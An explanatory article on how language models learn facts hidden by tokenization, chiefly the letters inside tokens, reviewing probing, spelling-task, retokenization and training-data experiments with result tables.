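# How language models infer information their input format hides from them

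## What does a language model read, and what does that leave out?

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large ones. The pieces, called tokens, can be words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks. The model receives each token as an ID number, without the letters inside it. Its input also leaves out the separate digits of a number and the width of a printed line. Models still learn a good deal about all of these, and about some facts that their training text never states outright. How they do this matters because developers sometimes try to keep dangerous or private information from a model by leaving it out of the training text.

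### From characters to numbers

UNC Charlotte's *TokenizationExamples* (2026) shows the tokenizer for OpenAI's model GPT-4 turning the sentence "soooo much rrrracing in Kannapolis this Summer!" into thirteen numbers: 708, 39721, 1790, 436, 637, 81, 4628, 304, 78311, 24751, 420, 19367, 0. A tokenizer is a fixed program that, before the model receives anything, cuts text into tokens and looks up each token's number in a list called the vocabulary. Common words such as "much" and "this" take one number each, while the stretched spellings and the place name take several. The thirteen numbers don't show that the third word starts with four r's.

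The numbers work as labels. In OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*, the word "red" in the middle of a sentence has the ID 2266, while "Red" at the start of a sentence has 7738. OpenAI adds that more frequent tokens tend to have lower IDs, but the model doesn't use that pattern. It uses the ID only to pick out a row in a table that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model uses in place of the ID (1,024 of them in the medium-sized version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019). If someone renumbered the vocabulary and shuffled the rows to match, the model would compute exactly what it computed before. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (Itzhak and Levy, 2021) describes a token as a symbol with "no internal structure". The model also receives each token's position in the sequence, but that position is counted in tokens,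 so the input doesn't include the distance in characters from the left margin.

Further layers of the network combine the embeddings and give a probability to every token that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Training compares the prediction with the token that followed. If the model gave that token probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is small when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p falls towards 0. The training program then adjusts all the model's numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. These numbers include the embeddings, which start out random.

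A word's embedding depends mostly on which words tend to appear near it. Jurafsky and Martin describe a reader who does not know the word "difficult" but sees it near "steep hill" and "decision", where "hard" has often appeared before. The reader can guess that the two words mean something similar. A model learns similar embeddings for them because similar predictions suit both. Counts of how often each pair of words appears close together, known as co-occurrence statistics, are enough to produce useful embeddings, and an older system named GloVe used little else. Spelling seems hard to learn this way because, as Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) point out in *What do tokens know about their characters*, there is no reason in advance for "dog" to be spelled d-o-g.

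### How a tokenizer decides where to cut

The most common way to build a tokenizer is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it for translation software. Such software typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle a word outside it, which is a serious problem in a language like German that forms new compounds freely. They built rare words out of smaller parts that had appeared in the software's training data.

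BPE starts with a body of text split into single characters. It counts every pair of neighbours, joins the most frequent pair into a new unit wherever it occurs, and counts again. Each join is a merge rule, and the developer decides how many to learn. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a tiny text, "set new new renew reset renew". The pair n and e occurs four times, so the first rule makes "ne". The second joins "ne" and w into "new". The third joins a space to the r after it. The fourth adds e, so counting pairs alone has produced a unit for the prefix "re-" at the start of a word.

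Real tokenizers learn tens of thousands of rules, and the one for OpenAI's GPT-4o has about 200,000 tokens. They usually start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so they can encode any script. Many cut long numbers into chunks of three digits before BPE begins. The model then receives a chunk such as "482" as a single ID, with no hundreds, tens or units marked.

To cut a new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the rules in the order it learned them, regardless of how common each pair is in the new text. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (Sato and Sasano, 2026) shows how this order affects the result, using the made-up word "abcd" after a space. If the rule joining b and c comes before the rule joining c and d, the word becomes "a" and "bcd". If those two rules are swapped, it becomes "ab" and "cd". So the letters determine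 where the cuts fall, although the model receives only the IDs of the pieces.

One effect is that the same word reaches the model in many disguises. Kaushal and Mahowald list what a GPT tokenizer does with "dictionary" and its relatives (the mark ␣ stands for a leading space):

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| dictionary | d + ictionary |
| ␣dictionary | ␣dictionary |
| dictionaries | d + iction + aries |
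| ␣dictionaries | ␣diction + aries |
| dicionary (misspelled) | d + icion + ary |

These five strings use eight different tokens. The ordinary singular in running text, ␣dictionary, shares no token with the other four. Kaushal and Mahowald estimated that a long word like this one, with all its forms and misspellings, would appear in more than 200 different tokenizations in one sixth of the Pile, a large public collection of training text. A person can see at a glance that the strings are related, but the model starts with an unrelated row of random numbers for each token and can learn the connection only from the surrounding tokens.

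### Three ways of being hidden

Encoding hides the letters in "dictionary" from the model. The original text contained them, and anyone with the vocabulary list can turn the IDs back into letters without loss, but the model doesn't have that list. The same is true of the digits inside a number token and the point where a printed line will run out.

Other facts are hidden because nobody wrote them down. Suppose a training text gives the distances between many pairs of cities but never their latitudes or longitudes. The coordinates are then a latent variable, a quantity that affects the text but never appears in it. A learner would have to work them out by combining many of the distances.

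In the remaining case, someone leaves information out on purpose. A developer may delete documents on some subject before training, or a user may leave a fact out of the prompt, the text the model receives when in use. The fact is still recorded elsewhere, and the remaining text might reveal it. Unlike in the other two cases, someone is trying to keep the fact hidden and can try to remove the clues as well as the fact itself.

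A model can learn a hidden fact only if the fact leaves a trace, meaning a pattern in the visible data that would be different if the fact were different. This principle should cover all of these cases, and most of the experiments in the coming sections test part of it. In English, for example, the word "an" comes before vowel sounds, so the tokens that follow it mostly begin with a, e, i, o or u. If "apple" began with a consonant, the token before it would more often be "a". The choice between "a" and "an" is therefore a trace of the next word's first letter, which the model never receives.

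A model can learn about a hidden fact from visible data only if the fact leaves a trace there. If the data would be equally probable whatever the fact's value, then by Bayes' rule they leave the odds between the possible values unchanged, however large or capable the model. Sato and Sasano created a nearly pure case of this by giving every word in a training text its own fixed random respelling and making each word a single token. The sentences kept their grammar, but the spellings no longer had any connection with how the words were used, and a test for letters in the resulting embeddings scored 50.0%, the same as guessing.

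A model can infer hidden information only if that information leaves a trace in the text, but a trace may not be enough. It can be so faint that it shows only across billions of words, or so indirect that a small network cannot represent the pattern. How much data and capacity a model needs has to be found by experiment. A trace can also determine only part of a fact. For example, a full table of distances between places determines the shape of a map, but the same distances fit a map that is upside down or mirrored.

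### How researchers find out what a model has learned

Behavioural tests, the obvious method, give the model a task that requires the hidden fact, such as spelling a word or swapping two of its letters. On CUTE, a 2024 set of such tasks, models were fairly good at recognising whether one string contains another and much worse at inserting or reordering characters. These results are hard to interpret on their own, because a model that spells a word correctly may have memorised the spelling from a web page, and one that misspells it may have the information but fail to use it.

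Researchers therefore also look inside the model, most often with a probe, which Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers* as a classifier trained to predict some property from the model's internal numbers. To probe for the letter "a", Kaushal and Mahowald collected equal numbers of tokens with and without it, trained a small network on about 80% of their embeddings, and tested it on the rest. The test has to use new tokens because each token has its own embedding, and a probe could memorise the answers for the tokens it was trained on. For the same reason, Kaushal and Mahowald kept related forms of a word together in either the training set or the test set, so that a probe trained on "dictionary" would not be tested on "dictionaries".

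A probe can find information that a behavioural test misses. In one task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe picked out the right answer from the model's last layer in 73.9% of the trials that the model had answered wrongly. Guessing would have been right about 2% of the time.

But the probe itself learns, so some of its success may not come from the embeddings. The usual check is to train the same probe on random numbers in place of the real embeddings. For single letters, this control scored around 50 out of 100 in Kaushal and Mahowald's tests, about what guessing would give. It scored 70 when the task was to tell whether one token sits inside another, as "ome" does in "some", because the probe had learned that strings like "en" occur inside many words. On that task, the embeddings of GPT-J, an open model from 2021, scored 87, which is a real gain over 70 but a much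 smaller one than a comparison with 50 would suggest.

A control that uses random numbers cannot reveal every shortcut a probe might take. Real embeddings carry information about a token's length, and longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can use length to predict fairly well whether a letter is present. When Sato and Sasano matched the lengths of the tokens with and without each letter, accuracy for GPT-J fell from 88.0% to 84.0%. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a similar problem in grammar, where a probe meant to detect nouns and verbs may instead recognise particular words and infer the category from them.

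Even a clean probe result shows only that the information is present. A probe is a separate program trained to detect one pattern, and it succeeds whenever that pattern is there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that high probe accuracy does not establish a causal role, because the model's own later layers may never use the information.

Researchers test whether a network uses an internal value by changing that value and watching the output. *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, from the Stanford AI Lab, gives an example with addition. A program adds 1, 3 and 5 by computing 1 + 3 = 4 and then 4 + 5 = 9. It adds 4, 5 and 6 by computing 4 + 5 = 9 and then 9 + 6 = 15. If the first sum is rerun with its intermediate 4 replaced by the 9 from the second, the output becomes 9 + 5 = 14. If a neural network adds in the same way, copying the matching internal values from the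 second run into the first should change its answer from 9 to 14. If the answer stays at 9, the network was not using those values as the intermediate sum.

Probes and interventions often disagree. Amnesic probing deletes whatever a probe detects and measures how the model's behaviour changes. The researchers who introduced it found that a high probe score need not come with a large effect on the task, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping values in the parts of the network that represented the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from those parts, but swapping their values no longer affected the answer.

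Itzhak and Levy ran into the same difficulty with spelling. Before training a model to fill in missing words, they added enough spelling information to its embeddings that a probe could spell 93.5% of tokens it had not been trained on. They trained a second copy from the usual random embeddings. After 1,000 training steps, the two copies' average losses on unseen text never differed by more than 0.01. They concluded that the model did not use the added spelling information, but also suggested that ordinary training might quickly teach a model whatever spelling the task requires. The near-identical learning curves fit both explanations equally well. A more direct test would be to remove the spelling information from a trained model and measure what it could no longer do.

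## How much do models know about the letters in words?

Language models learn a good deal about spelling. A token's embedding usually holds enough information to tell whether the word contains a given letter, and sometimes enough to spell the whole word. Models can spell most common words, but they do much worse when they have to rearrange a word's letters in one step.

### Spelling words from their embeddings

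The first measurements, from 2021 and 2022, cover models that are old and small by current standards. Itzhak and Levy built a probe called SpellingBee, which spells out a token one letter at a time. For "cats", it predicts the first letter from the token's embedding, then the second from the embedding and the "c", and so on to the end of the word. They trained the probe on 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary and tested it on 1,000 others, counting an answer as correct only if every letter was right.

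The SpellingBee probe correctly spelled 32.9% of the unseen tokens from GPT-2 Medium and 31.8% of those from RoBERTa-Large, a model trained to fill in missing words. For AraBERT, an Arabic model, it reached 40.9%. When Itzhak and Levy replaced the embeddings with random numbers, the probe spelled no tokens correctly, so learning which letters tend to follow each other was not enough.

Part of this success came from related words, such as "dog" and "dogs". To measure how much, Itzhak and Levy removed from the training set the 20 tokens most similar to each test token, along with every token that shared its dictionary form. The share of tokens spelled exactly from their embeddings alone fell by about half, to 16.5% for GPT-2, 17.7% for RoBERTa and 19.5% for AraBERT.

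A low score from SpellingBee is weak evidence that a model's embeddings lack spelling information, because the probe may miss information that is present. Itzhak and Levy also tested CharacterBERT, a model that builds its embeddings from the letters of each word. With related words removed, SpellingBee spelled only 12.9% of whole words from CharacterBERT, compared with 9.9% from the smaller version of RoBERTa, which never receives letters. Either CharacterBERT discards much of the spelling, or the probe is poor at detecting it.

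### Testing for one letter at a time

Kaushal and Mahowald tested an easier task, deciding whether a token contains a given letter. They reported F1 scores, which penalise both missed letters and false alarms. GPT-J scored 93.7, GPT-2 scored 84.3, and GloVe, the older system that relies on co-occurrence statistics, scored 67.6. Guessing gives about 50.

The result also held for other scripts. With embeddings from a multilingual model, the probe scored 81 for both Latin and Cyrillic letters, 79 for Devanagari (the script of Hindi) and 76 for Arabic. But in this test Kaushal and Mahowald did not keep related word forms together, so some of the success may again come from pairs like "dog" and "dogs".

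They also checked whether the probe detected only the first letters of words, which a model might learn from alphabetical lists. For GPT-J, it detected 95.2% of first letters and 94.5% of second letters, and it still did better than chance on letters ten or more places into a token. It did no better on common tokens than on rare ones, so the model had not just memorised the spellings of a few frequent words.

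The table compares these 2022 scores with those Sato and Sasano measured in 2026, before and after they matched token lengths. Guessing would again give 50%.

| Model | 2022 headline score (F1) | 2026 accuracy, lengths not matched | 2026 accuracy, lengths matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.7 | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-2 | 84.3 | 79.4 | 75.5 |
| BERT (uncased) | 77.5 | 69.1 | 67.1 |

Length explains only four of the nearly ten points that GPT-J lost. To explain the rest, Sato and Sasano argue that the headline scores in Kaushal and Mahowald's 2022 paper covered only the letter z. They infer this from the paper's chart of scores by letter, but Kaushal and Mahowald describe the headline scores as averages over all 26 letters.

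Kaushal and Mahowald's figures for individual letters make an average of 93.7 hard to believe. They write that the rare letters j, w, x, q and z were the easiest for GPT-J, all scoring above 93, while u, a, o and e scored between 83 and 86. Even on the very generous assumptions that the five rare letters scored 100, the four vowels 86 and the other 17 letters 93, the average would be (5 × 100 + 4 × 86 + 17 × 93) / 26, or about 93.3. The 93.7 could be a true average only if some of the other 17 letters also scored above 93, in which case the list of easy letters is incomplete.

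So Sato and Sasano are probably right that the headline figure is not an average over the alphabet. The written figures are not enough to confirm that it is the score for z, although a score of 93.7 would fit. Sato and Sasano's 84.0% is the better figure for GPT-J. It may be slightly lower than an equal average over the letters, because their method gives more weight to common letters, which are harder to detect.

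A probe could get a perfect score on this test without identifying where a letter appears in a token or how many times, such as the three "a"s in "banana". Long tokens are also harder than short ones. In a small model that Sato and Sasano trained, accuracy fell from 80.4% for tokens of up to three letters to 62.3% for tokens of seven or more.

### Using the letters

*CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) tests whether models can use the letters in words by giving them written instructions for tasks such as spelling a word, checking whether it contains a letter, and inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping letters. *StochasTok* (2025) reproduces examples in which adding "b" after every "e" in "there" gives "thebreb", and swapping "t" and "r" gives "rhete".

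Most of the letter tasks had a matching version with whole words, such as swapping "the" and "is" in "the sky is blue". A model that passes the word version and fails the letter version can follow the instruction but has trouble with the letters.

Edman and colleagues found that open models from 2024 spelled common words very well. The models could usually tell whether a sentence contained a given word, but were much worse at telling whether a word contained a given letter. Command R+ scored 72.8 points lower at inserting letters than at inserting words. Edman and colleagues suspected that the models spelled well because their training data included similar exercises.

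In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison by training pairs of models from scratch, one reading ordinary tokens and the other reading bytes, which for English text means one character at a time. They then trained both on tasks like those in CUTE, so a lack of practice cannot explain a failure. In the tests, they asked for only the final answer, which kept the models from spelling out the word first.

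The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the largest model that read ordinary tokens. This model had 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| Task | Letters in ordinary words | Letters in random strings | Words in a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 81.8 | 99.8 | – |
| Deletion | 41.1 | 99.0 | 98.1 |
| Substitution | 32.0 | 94.8 | 99.4 |
| Insertion | 31.5 | 95.1 | 98.7 |
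| Swapping | 18.0 | 89.5 | 98.8 |

The letter tasks are easy for a network that receives the letters. The byte model of the same size scored at least 99.8% on every one, and even the smallest, with 200 million parameters, averaged 99.2% over the whole set.

The model swaps letters correctly 89.5% of the time on the random strings in the table. A string like "bdj" is unlikely to have its own token, so the tokenizer probably splits it into very short pieces, and the model receives most of the letters separately. The model has therefore learned how to swap letters, and seems to fail mainly when a token hides them.

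But missing spellings can't explain the whole failure, because the same model spells 81.8% of ordinary words correctly. If it could recall a word's spelling internally and then swap letters as well as it does in random strings, it should succeed about 73% of the time (0.818 × 0.895), but it succeeds only 18% of the time. The 73% is a rough estimate, because the word lists may differ between tasks, but the gap is very large. A likely reason is that the model can spell a word one letter at a time, using the letters it has already written, whereas to swap letters it has to locate both of them inside a token and produce an unfamiliar string straight away.

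Between 200 million and 3 billion parameters, scores rose from 51.7% to 81.8% on the spelling task and from 4.0% to 18.0% on the swapping task. These are all small research models, so their scores don't show what the largest commercial models can do.

### Counting letters and finding their positions

In 2024, "How many r's are there in strawberry?" became a well-known example of a simple question that language models got wrong. Uzan and Pinter (2025) turned it into a large test, *CharBench*, with questions about words and other strings of four to ten characters. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest version of Llama 3.1.

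Counting how often a given letter appears in a word was the easiest of the four tasks. The models averaged 77.3% accuracy, and GPT-4o reached 89.5%. Accuracy fell as the correct count rose, so the average may be high partly because most letters occur only once in a word. The models averaged 48.0% when counting how many different letters a word contains.

Finding a letter's position was harder. The models averaged 43.6% accuracy for a letter's first occurrence and 32.4% for its last. They were less accurate when the letter was inside a longer token, which fits Sato and Sasano's finding that longer tokens are harder to probe. How the tokenizer split a word affected counting accuracy less than the word's length and the number of times the letter occurred.

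All these relationships were fairly weak. The average correlation between success at finding a letter's first occurrence and the length of the token containing it was −0.23, which corresponds to only about 5% of the variation in the results. Tokenization makes letters hard for models to identify, but the way a word is tokenized doesn't predict well which questions a model will get wrong.

The best evidence on more recent commercial models is anecdotal. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the most advanced models answered the strawberry question correctly when asked directly. Small variations in the question could still lead ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini to answer incorrectly. Gemini failed when the question misspelled "strawberry" with an extra "r" and added a distracting remark in parentheses. These examples came from a few attempts to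 make the models fail, so they give no error rate, and all three companies have since released newer models. The paper also presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question. If so, a correct answer to it is weak evidence that a model knows the letters in other words.

None of these tests compares the same commercial model with and without written reasoning, but there is good reason to expect a difference. When a model writes "s t r a w b e r r y" with spaces, each letter becomes a separate token that the model can read in later steps, so it only has to count them. Uzan and Pinter note that telling a model to spell the word first, or letting it run a short program, reduces the problem.

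Spelling a word out does not guarantee that a model will count its letters correctly. In a transcript from *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025), a model correctly wrote S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y and then counted two r's instead of three. The separate letters were already in its context, so tokenization alone cannot explain the error. The model may have repeated a familiar wrong answer or miscounted.

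### Reading words cut in unusual places

Splitting a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens also reveals what a model has learned about spelling. For example, a tokenizer might always encode "probable" as a single token, even though its vocabulary also contains "prob" and "able". Someone can override the tokenizer's choice and give the model the two shorter tokens instead. The text is the same, but the model receives different token IDs, in a combination that rarely or never appeared in its training data.

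In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) tested this with OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it a Wikipedia passage cut into unusual tokens, followed by the same passage in its normal tokens, and told it that the two texts were identical. They measured how well it predicted the second copy. The average penalty per token, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token, was about 0.06, compared with about 2.5 without the first copy. This is equivalent to raising p from about 8% to 94%.

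The model learned this skill during training. Its predictions without an earlier copy stopped improving, but its predictions with an earlier copy split into unusual tokens kept getting better. To use that copy, the model has to connect "prob" and "able" with "probable", which requires some knowledge of spelling. It doesn't need to know every letter, because it can learn how tokens combine without learning which letters each one contains.

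Jain and colleagues call this ability retokenization symmetry, and they found that it is only partial. As training went on, unusual tokens made less difference inside the model in most layers but more in the last one. OLMo 2 solved fewer programming problems when the instructions were written in unusual tokens, although it solved a few only in that form. Qwen3-8B did almost as well with unusual tokens, but the performance of Gemma and Pythia models dropped much more.

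### Rebuilding words from single letters

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave models whole questions split into single characters. On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) scored 96.8% with normal tokens and lost only 3.5 points with single characters. Qwen2.5 (7 billion) lost 2.3 points from 95.6%. Llama 3.2 (3 billion) did much worse, losing 35.8 points from 88.6%.

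Yang and colleagues tested whether the models worked with the letters directly or first put the words back together. At each layer, they compared the model's internal numbers at every character with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and kept the five closest matches. They counted a word as recovered if its original token was among the matches, such as "gas" for the input g, a, s. At the best layer, Gemma recovered about 96% of the original tokens, Llama between 56% and 71%, and Qwen between 51% and 55%.

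Yang and colleagues then tested whether the models used these recovered words. At the positions of each word's letters, they subtracted the part of the model's internal numbers that pointed towards the word's token. When they did this from an early layer onwards, the models answered many more questions wrongly, but starting in a late layer made little difference. They concluded that the models need the recovered words early on and can do without them once later layers have used them. However, starting early also changes more layers, so some of the extra errors may come from the amount of interference.

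In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues blocked attention between letters of the same word to see how the models combine them. Attention is the mechanism these models use to bring information from one position in the text to another. Blocking it in the first five layers reduced the number of recovered words, and blocking it from an early layer onwards also lowered the models' scores on the questions. Blocking it only in later layers had much less effect.

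The recovery scores do not explain why some models cope better than others. Qwen recovered the smallest share of words but lost the fewest points on the science questions, while Llama recovered more words and lost far more points. The method can find a word only if the model represents it in a form close to its usual embedding, so Qwen may rebuild words in a form that the method misses. Qwen may also get some of its answers from the letters without rebuilding every word. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, however, larger models recovered more words in their early layers and lost fewer points.

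Models that read bytes from the start seem to build similar units. Wang and colleagues had their 1-billion-parameter byte model copy phrases with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention gathered near the ends of the original words, although the input didn't mark them. They then grouped the bytes into chunks averaging about four bytes and had 7 of the model's 28 layers process one averaged set of numbers per chunk. Without retraining, the model performed almost as well as before.

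These experiments suggest that language models do much of their processing on units closer to words than to letters, even when their input consists of letters. This would help explain why a model can answer a science question that arrives one letter at a time but fail to swap two letters in a common word. It can answer the question by turning the letters into words and working with those, but swapping letters requires it to recover details that its other tasks seldom require.

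## How does spelling get into a model that never sees letters?

A language model learns spelling indirectly, from patterns in how tokens occur near each other. Some of these patterns come from the language. English adverbs often end in "-ly", for example, so a word's role in a sentence is a clue to its letters. Others come from the tokenizer, because a word's letters determine where the tokenizer splits it. Training text also includes some passages that spell words out, which could teach a model spelling directly.

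Sato and Sasano separated several of these sources by changing the training text or the tokenizer and then training a new model. Their main model was nanoGPT, a small network similar in design to GPT-2, trained on about 13 billion tokens of English web text. Their probe for single letters scored 66.7% with an ordinary BPE tokenizer and 61.2% when every whole word was a single token, compared with 50% for guessing.

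### Scrambling the training text

Sato and Sasano scrambled the text in two ways. One gave every vocabulary item a fixed random respelling, as in the first section, so "She dreams she is dreaming" became "wij gkaswd wij dj qwdmfans". The other replaced each letter at random every time it appeared, which gave "xwe kmdaws dmj ie dkjsrumez". The table shows the probe's accuracy in percent.

| | Ordinary text | Respelled words | Random letters |
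|---|---|---|---|
| BPE tokens | 66.7 | 53.8 | 58.2 |
| Whole words as tokens | 61.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

When each token is a whole word, both kinds of scrambling break the connection between spelling and use, and accuracy falls to chance. With BPE, accuracy stays above chance even when the letters are random. Random letters have no grammar, meaning or spelling rules, so the remaining 8.2 points must come from how the tokenizer splits words.

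Sato and Sasano attribute the fall from 66.7% to 53.8% to the lost connection between a word's form and its meaning. But respelling the words also removes the usual patterns of English spelling and breaks any passage that spells a word out, since the new spelling of "the" is unrelated to the replacements for "t", "h" and "e". The fall therefore combines several effects, and separating them requires other experiments.

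### Grammar

Kaushal and Mahowald estimate that about 12% of words in American English contain a "y", compared with 85% of adverbs. Learning that a word is an adverb therefore raises the odds that it contains a "y" about 42-fold, from 12:88 to 85:15. A model can learn which words are adverbs without receiving any letters, because "quickly" and "slowly" appear in similar places in sentences and so get similar embeddings.

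This clue helps much less across a whole vocabulary, because most words are not adverbs. Suppose 5% are. Out of 2,000 words, 240 would contain a "y", and 85 of those would be adverbs. Of the 1,760 words without a "y", only 15 would be adverbs. A probe that predicted a "y" in every adverb and in no other word would correctly classify about 35% of the words with a "y" and 99% of those without. On a test with equal numbers of each, it would score about 67%.

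Kaushal and Mahowald measured the effect by training probes on grammatical labels instead of embeddings. One set of labels came from spaCy, a language-processing program, and gave each token's part of speech and whether it named something such as a person. For another set, they trained a tagger on GPT-J's embeddings to give a probability for each label. The table shows F1 scores for the easiest and hardest letters to detect.

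| Letter | spaCy labels | GPT-J tagger | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 64.6 | 66.8 | 40.3 |
| y | 62.0 | 64.9 | 48.7 |
| e | 62.1 | 62.3 | 47.3 |
| b | 48.9 | 55.1 | 48.3 |
| m | 48.1 | 55.6 | 46.1 |
| q | 43.8 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Average of all 26 | 52.3 | 61.2 | 49.7 |

The letter "s" scores well because it marks plural nouns and verbs such as "walks", while "q" has no such role. The spaCy average probably understates what grammar can reveal, because spaCy labels whole words and many tokens are fragments. The GPT-J average may overstate it, because the tagger's probabilities come from embeddings that already contain spelling information and may retain some of it. Even the higher average leaves much unexplained, since GPT-J's full embeddings scored at least 83 on every letter, well above the best score for any letter in the table.

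Sato and Sasano also tested the role of grammar by removing word endings from the training text. Lemmatization, which turns "books" into "book" and "walked" into "walk", gave a probe accuracy of 58.2%. Stemming, which also removes endings such as "-ly" and "-ful", gave 57.3%. They compare these scores with the whole-word baseline of 61.2%, so the drops are 3.0 and 3.9 points. However, they write in one place that these models used whole words and in another that the models used BPE. If the models used BPE, the right baseline would be 66.7%, and the drops would be 8.5 and 9.4 points.

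### Words that share letters and meaning

Some groups of English words share both letters and a meaning, such as "slip", "slide" and "slope", or "grab", "grasp" and "grip". Because such words tend to have similar embeddings, a probe that has learned that "slip" and "slide" contain an "l" might correctly predict that "slope" does too.

To test this, Sato and Sasano kept words with the same letter pair together when they split the vocabulary into training and test sets. If the target letter was "l", for example, all words with "sl" went into the same set, so the probe could not be trained on "slip" and then tested on "slope". Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 57.3% when they grouped words by the letter before the target, and to 57.8% when they grouped them by the letter after it.

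These drops don't measure shared meaning alone. For the letter "y", grouping words by the letter before it puts all the "-ly" adverbs together, which removes a grammatical clue. The grouping also tends to keep related forms such as "dog" and "dogs" in the same set, which would lower the score whatever the words mean.

Pimentel, McCarthy and colleagues (2019) measured the link between sound and meaning more directly in *Meaning to Form*. They trained two networks to predict a word's sounds one at a time, and gave one of them an embedding of the word's meaning. They used 6,040 English words that do not divide into smaller meaningful parts, which excludes words with endings like "-ly". Without the meaning, the average uncertainty was 3.401 bits per sound, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The meaning reduced this by 0.110 bits, or 3.24%. After they controlled for part of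 speech, the reduction was 2.50%. The word beginnings most clearly linked to meaning included "sl-", "gl-", "fl-" and "sn-".

In a yes-or-no test where both answers are equally likely, even a clue that removes only 2.5% of the uncertainty is enough to be right about 59% of the time. Pimentel and colleagues studied sounds, not letters, so this figure does not translate directly into a probe score, but it does show that a weak link between form and meaning could account for a drop of three or four points.

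### The same word cut in different ways

A model can receive the same word as many different tokens, as happens with "dictionary" and its relatives. Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that this variety encourages a model to learn spelling. It could learn the meaning of each combination of tokens separately, but knowing the letters in each token would let it handle all the combinations, including new ones. They counted more than 200 tokenizations for a typical long word. Fewer than 20 came from correct spellings with different capitals or spacing, and most of the rest came from misspellings and other variants. For example, the typo "playsstation" becomes "plays" and "station", which links both tokens to the name of the games console.

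Kaushal and Mahowald tested the idea by splitting words into tokens in more varied ways. They trained embeddings on a 1.1-billion-character sample of the Pile, using a simple method that predicts a word from its neighbours. They sometimes replaced a word's usual tokens with a random pair of tokens from the vocabulary that spelled the same word. For example, "schematics" is usually split into "sche", "mat" and "ics", but it could instead be split into "schema" and "tics", or "schematic" and "s".

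| Chance of a random split for each word | Probe score (F1) |
|---|---|
| 0% (the usual tokens) | 63.2 |
| 5% | 66.0 |
| 10% | 65.6 |
| 20% | 64.2 |
| 50% | 62.3 |

A little variety in how words are split helps because a token then appears in the same contexts as the shorter tokens that spell it. Too much hurts, probably because the amount of text is fixed, so each random split leaves fewer examples from which to learn the usual tokens' embeddings. The best rate of random splitting might be higher with more text, but Kaushal and Mahowald did not test this. The largest gain was only 2.8 points, but it was consistent across repeated runs.

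*StochasTok* (2025) found a much larger effect in models that work like modern chatbots. It trained a model with 50 million parameters while randomly splitting some tokens into two shorter ones, with about one attempted split for every ten tokens. It then used ordinary tokens to train the model further on questions about letters, such as which of four words contains the most "n"s. The model soon answered almost perfectly, while a model that received only ordinary tokens in both stages never reached high accuracy.

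Random splitting did not lower the model's scores on standard language tests, and it worked across a tenfold range of splitting rates. It also helped when introduced after the main training. A model trained for 30,000 steps with ordinary tokens mastered the letter questions after 2,000 more steps with random splits, but not after 2,000 more with ordinary tokens.

These results show that varied tokenization can teach a model a great deal about spelling, but not how much ordinary models learn this way, because the tokenization of a word in their training text varies only with things like spacing, capitals and typing errors.

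### The order of the merge rules

A tokenizer can reveal letters even if it always cuts a given word the same way, because the letters near a possible cut affect whether the tokenizer makes it. In the "abcd" example from the first section, Sato and Sasano use these rules, in this order: ␣ + a, b + c, c + d, ␣a + b, bc + d, ␣a + bc.

1. The space joins "a", leaving ␣a, b, c, d.
2. "b" joins "c", leaving ␣a, bc, d.
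3. The next two rules do nothing, because "b" and "c" are no longer separate.
4. "bc" joins "d", leaving ␣a, bcd.
5. The last rule does nothing, because "bc" is now part of "bcd".

If c + d came before b + c, the result would be ␣ab and cd. With the original order, no token ending in "b" can come directly before a token beginning with "c" in the same word, because the tokenizer would already have joined the two letters. A model can learn that certain tokens never follow certain others. In this example, all the tokens that begin with "c" share the same restriction, which gives the model a reason to represent them similarly.

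This kind of evidence comes entirely from which tokens can be neighbours. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* that BPE can produce a sequence of tokens exactly when it can produce every neighbouring pair in the sequence. They also give an example of a model that has learned about an impossible pair. After the tokens "Hello" and "␣wor", a version of OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters gives "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005, but after "Hello" alone it gives "␣world" a probability of 0.03. The tokenizer always encodes "␣world" as one token, so "␣wor" was never followed by "ld" in the training data.

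*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect with the unfinished phrase "natural language processin". The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gives the final "g" a probability of 0.002, although it is the obvious next letter. The tokenizer has a single token for "processing", so the separate tokens "␣process" and "in" are evidence that the next letter is not "g". These examples show that real models learn about impossible pairs, but a model could memorise common cases like these without learning the letters involved.

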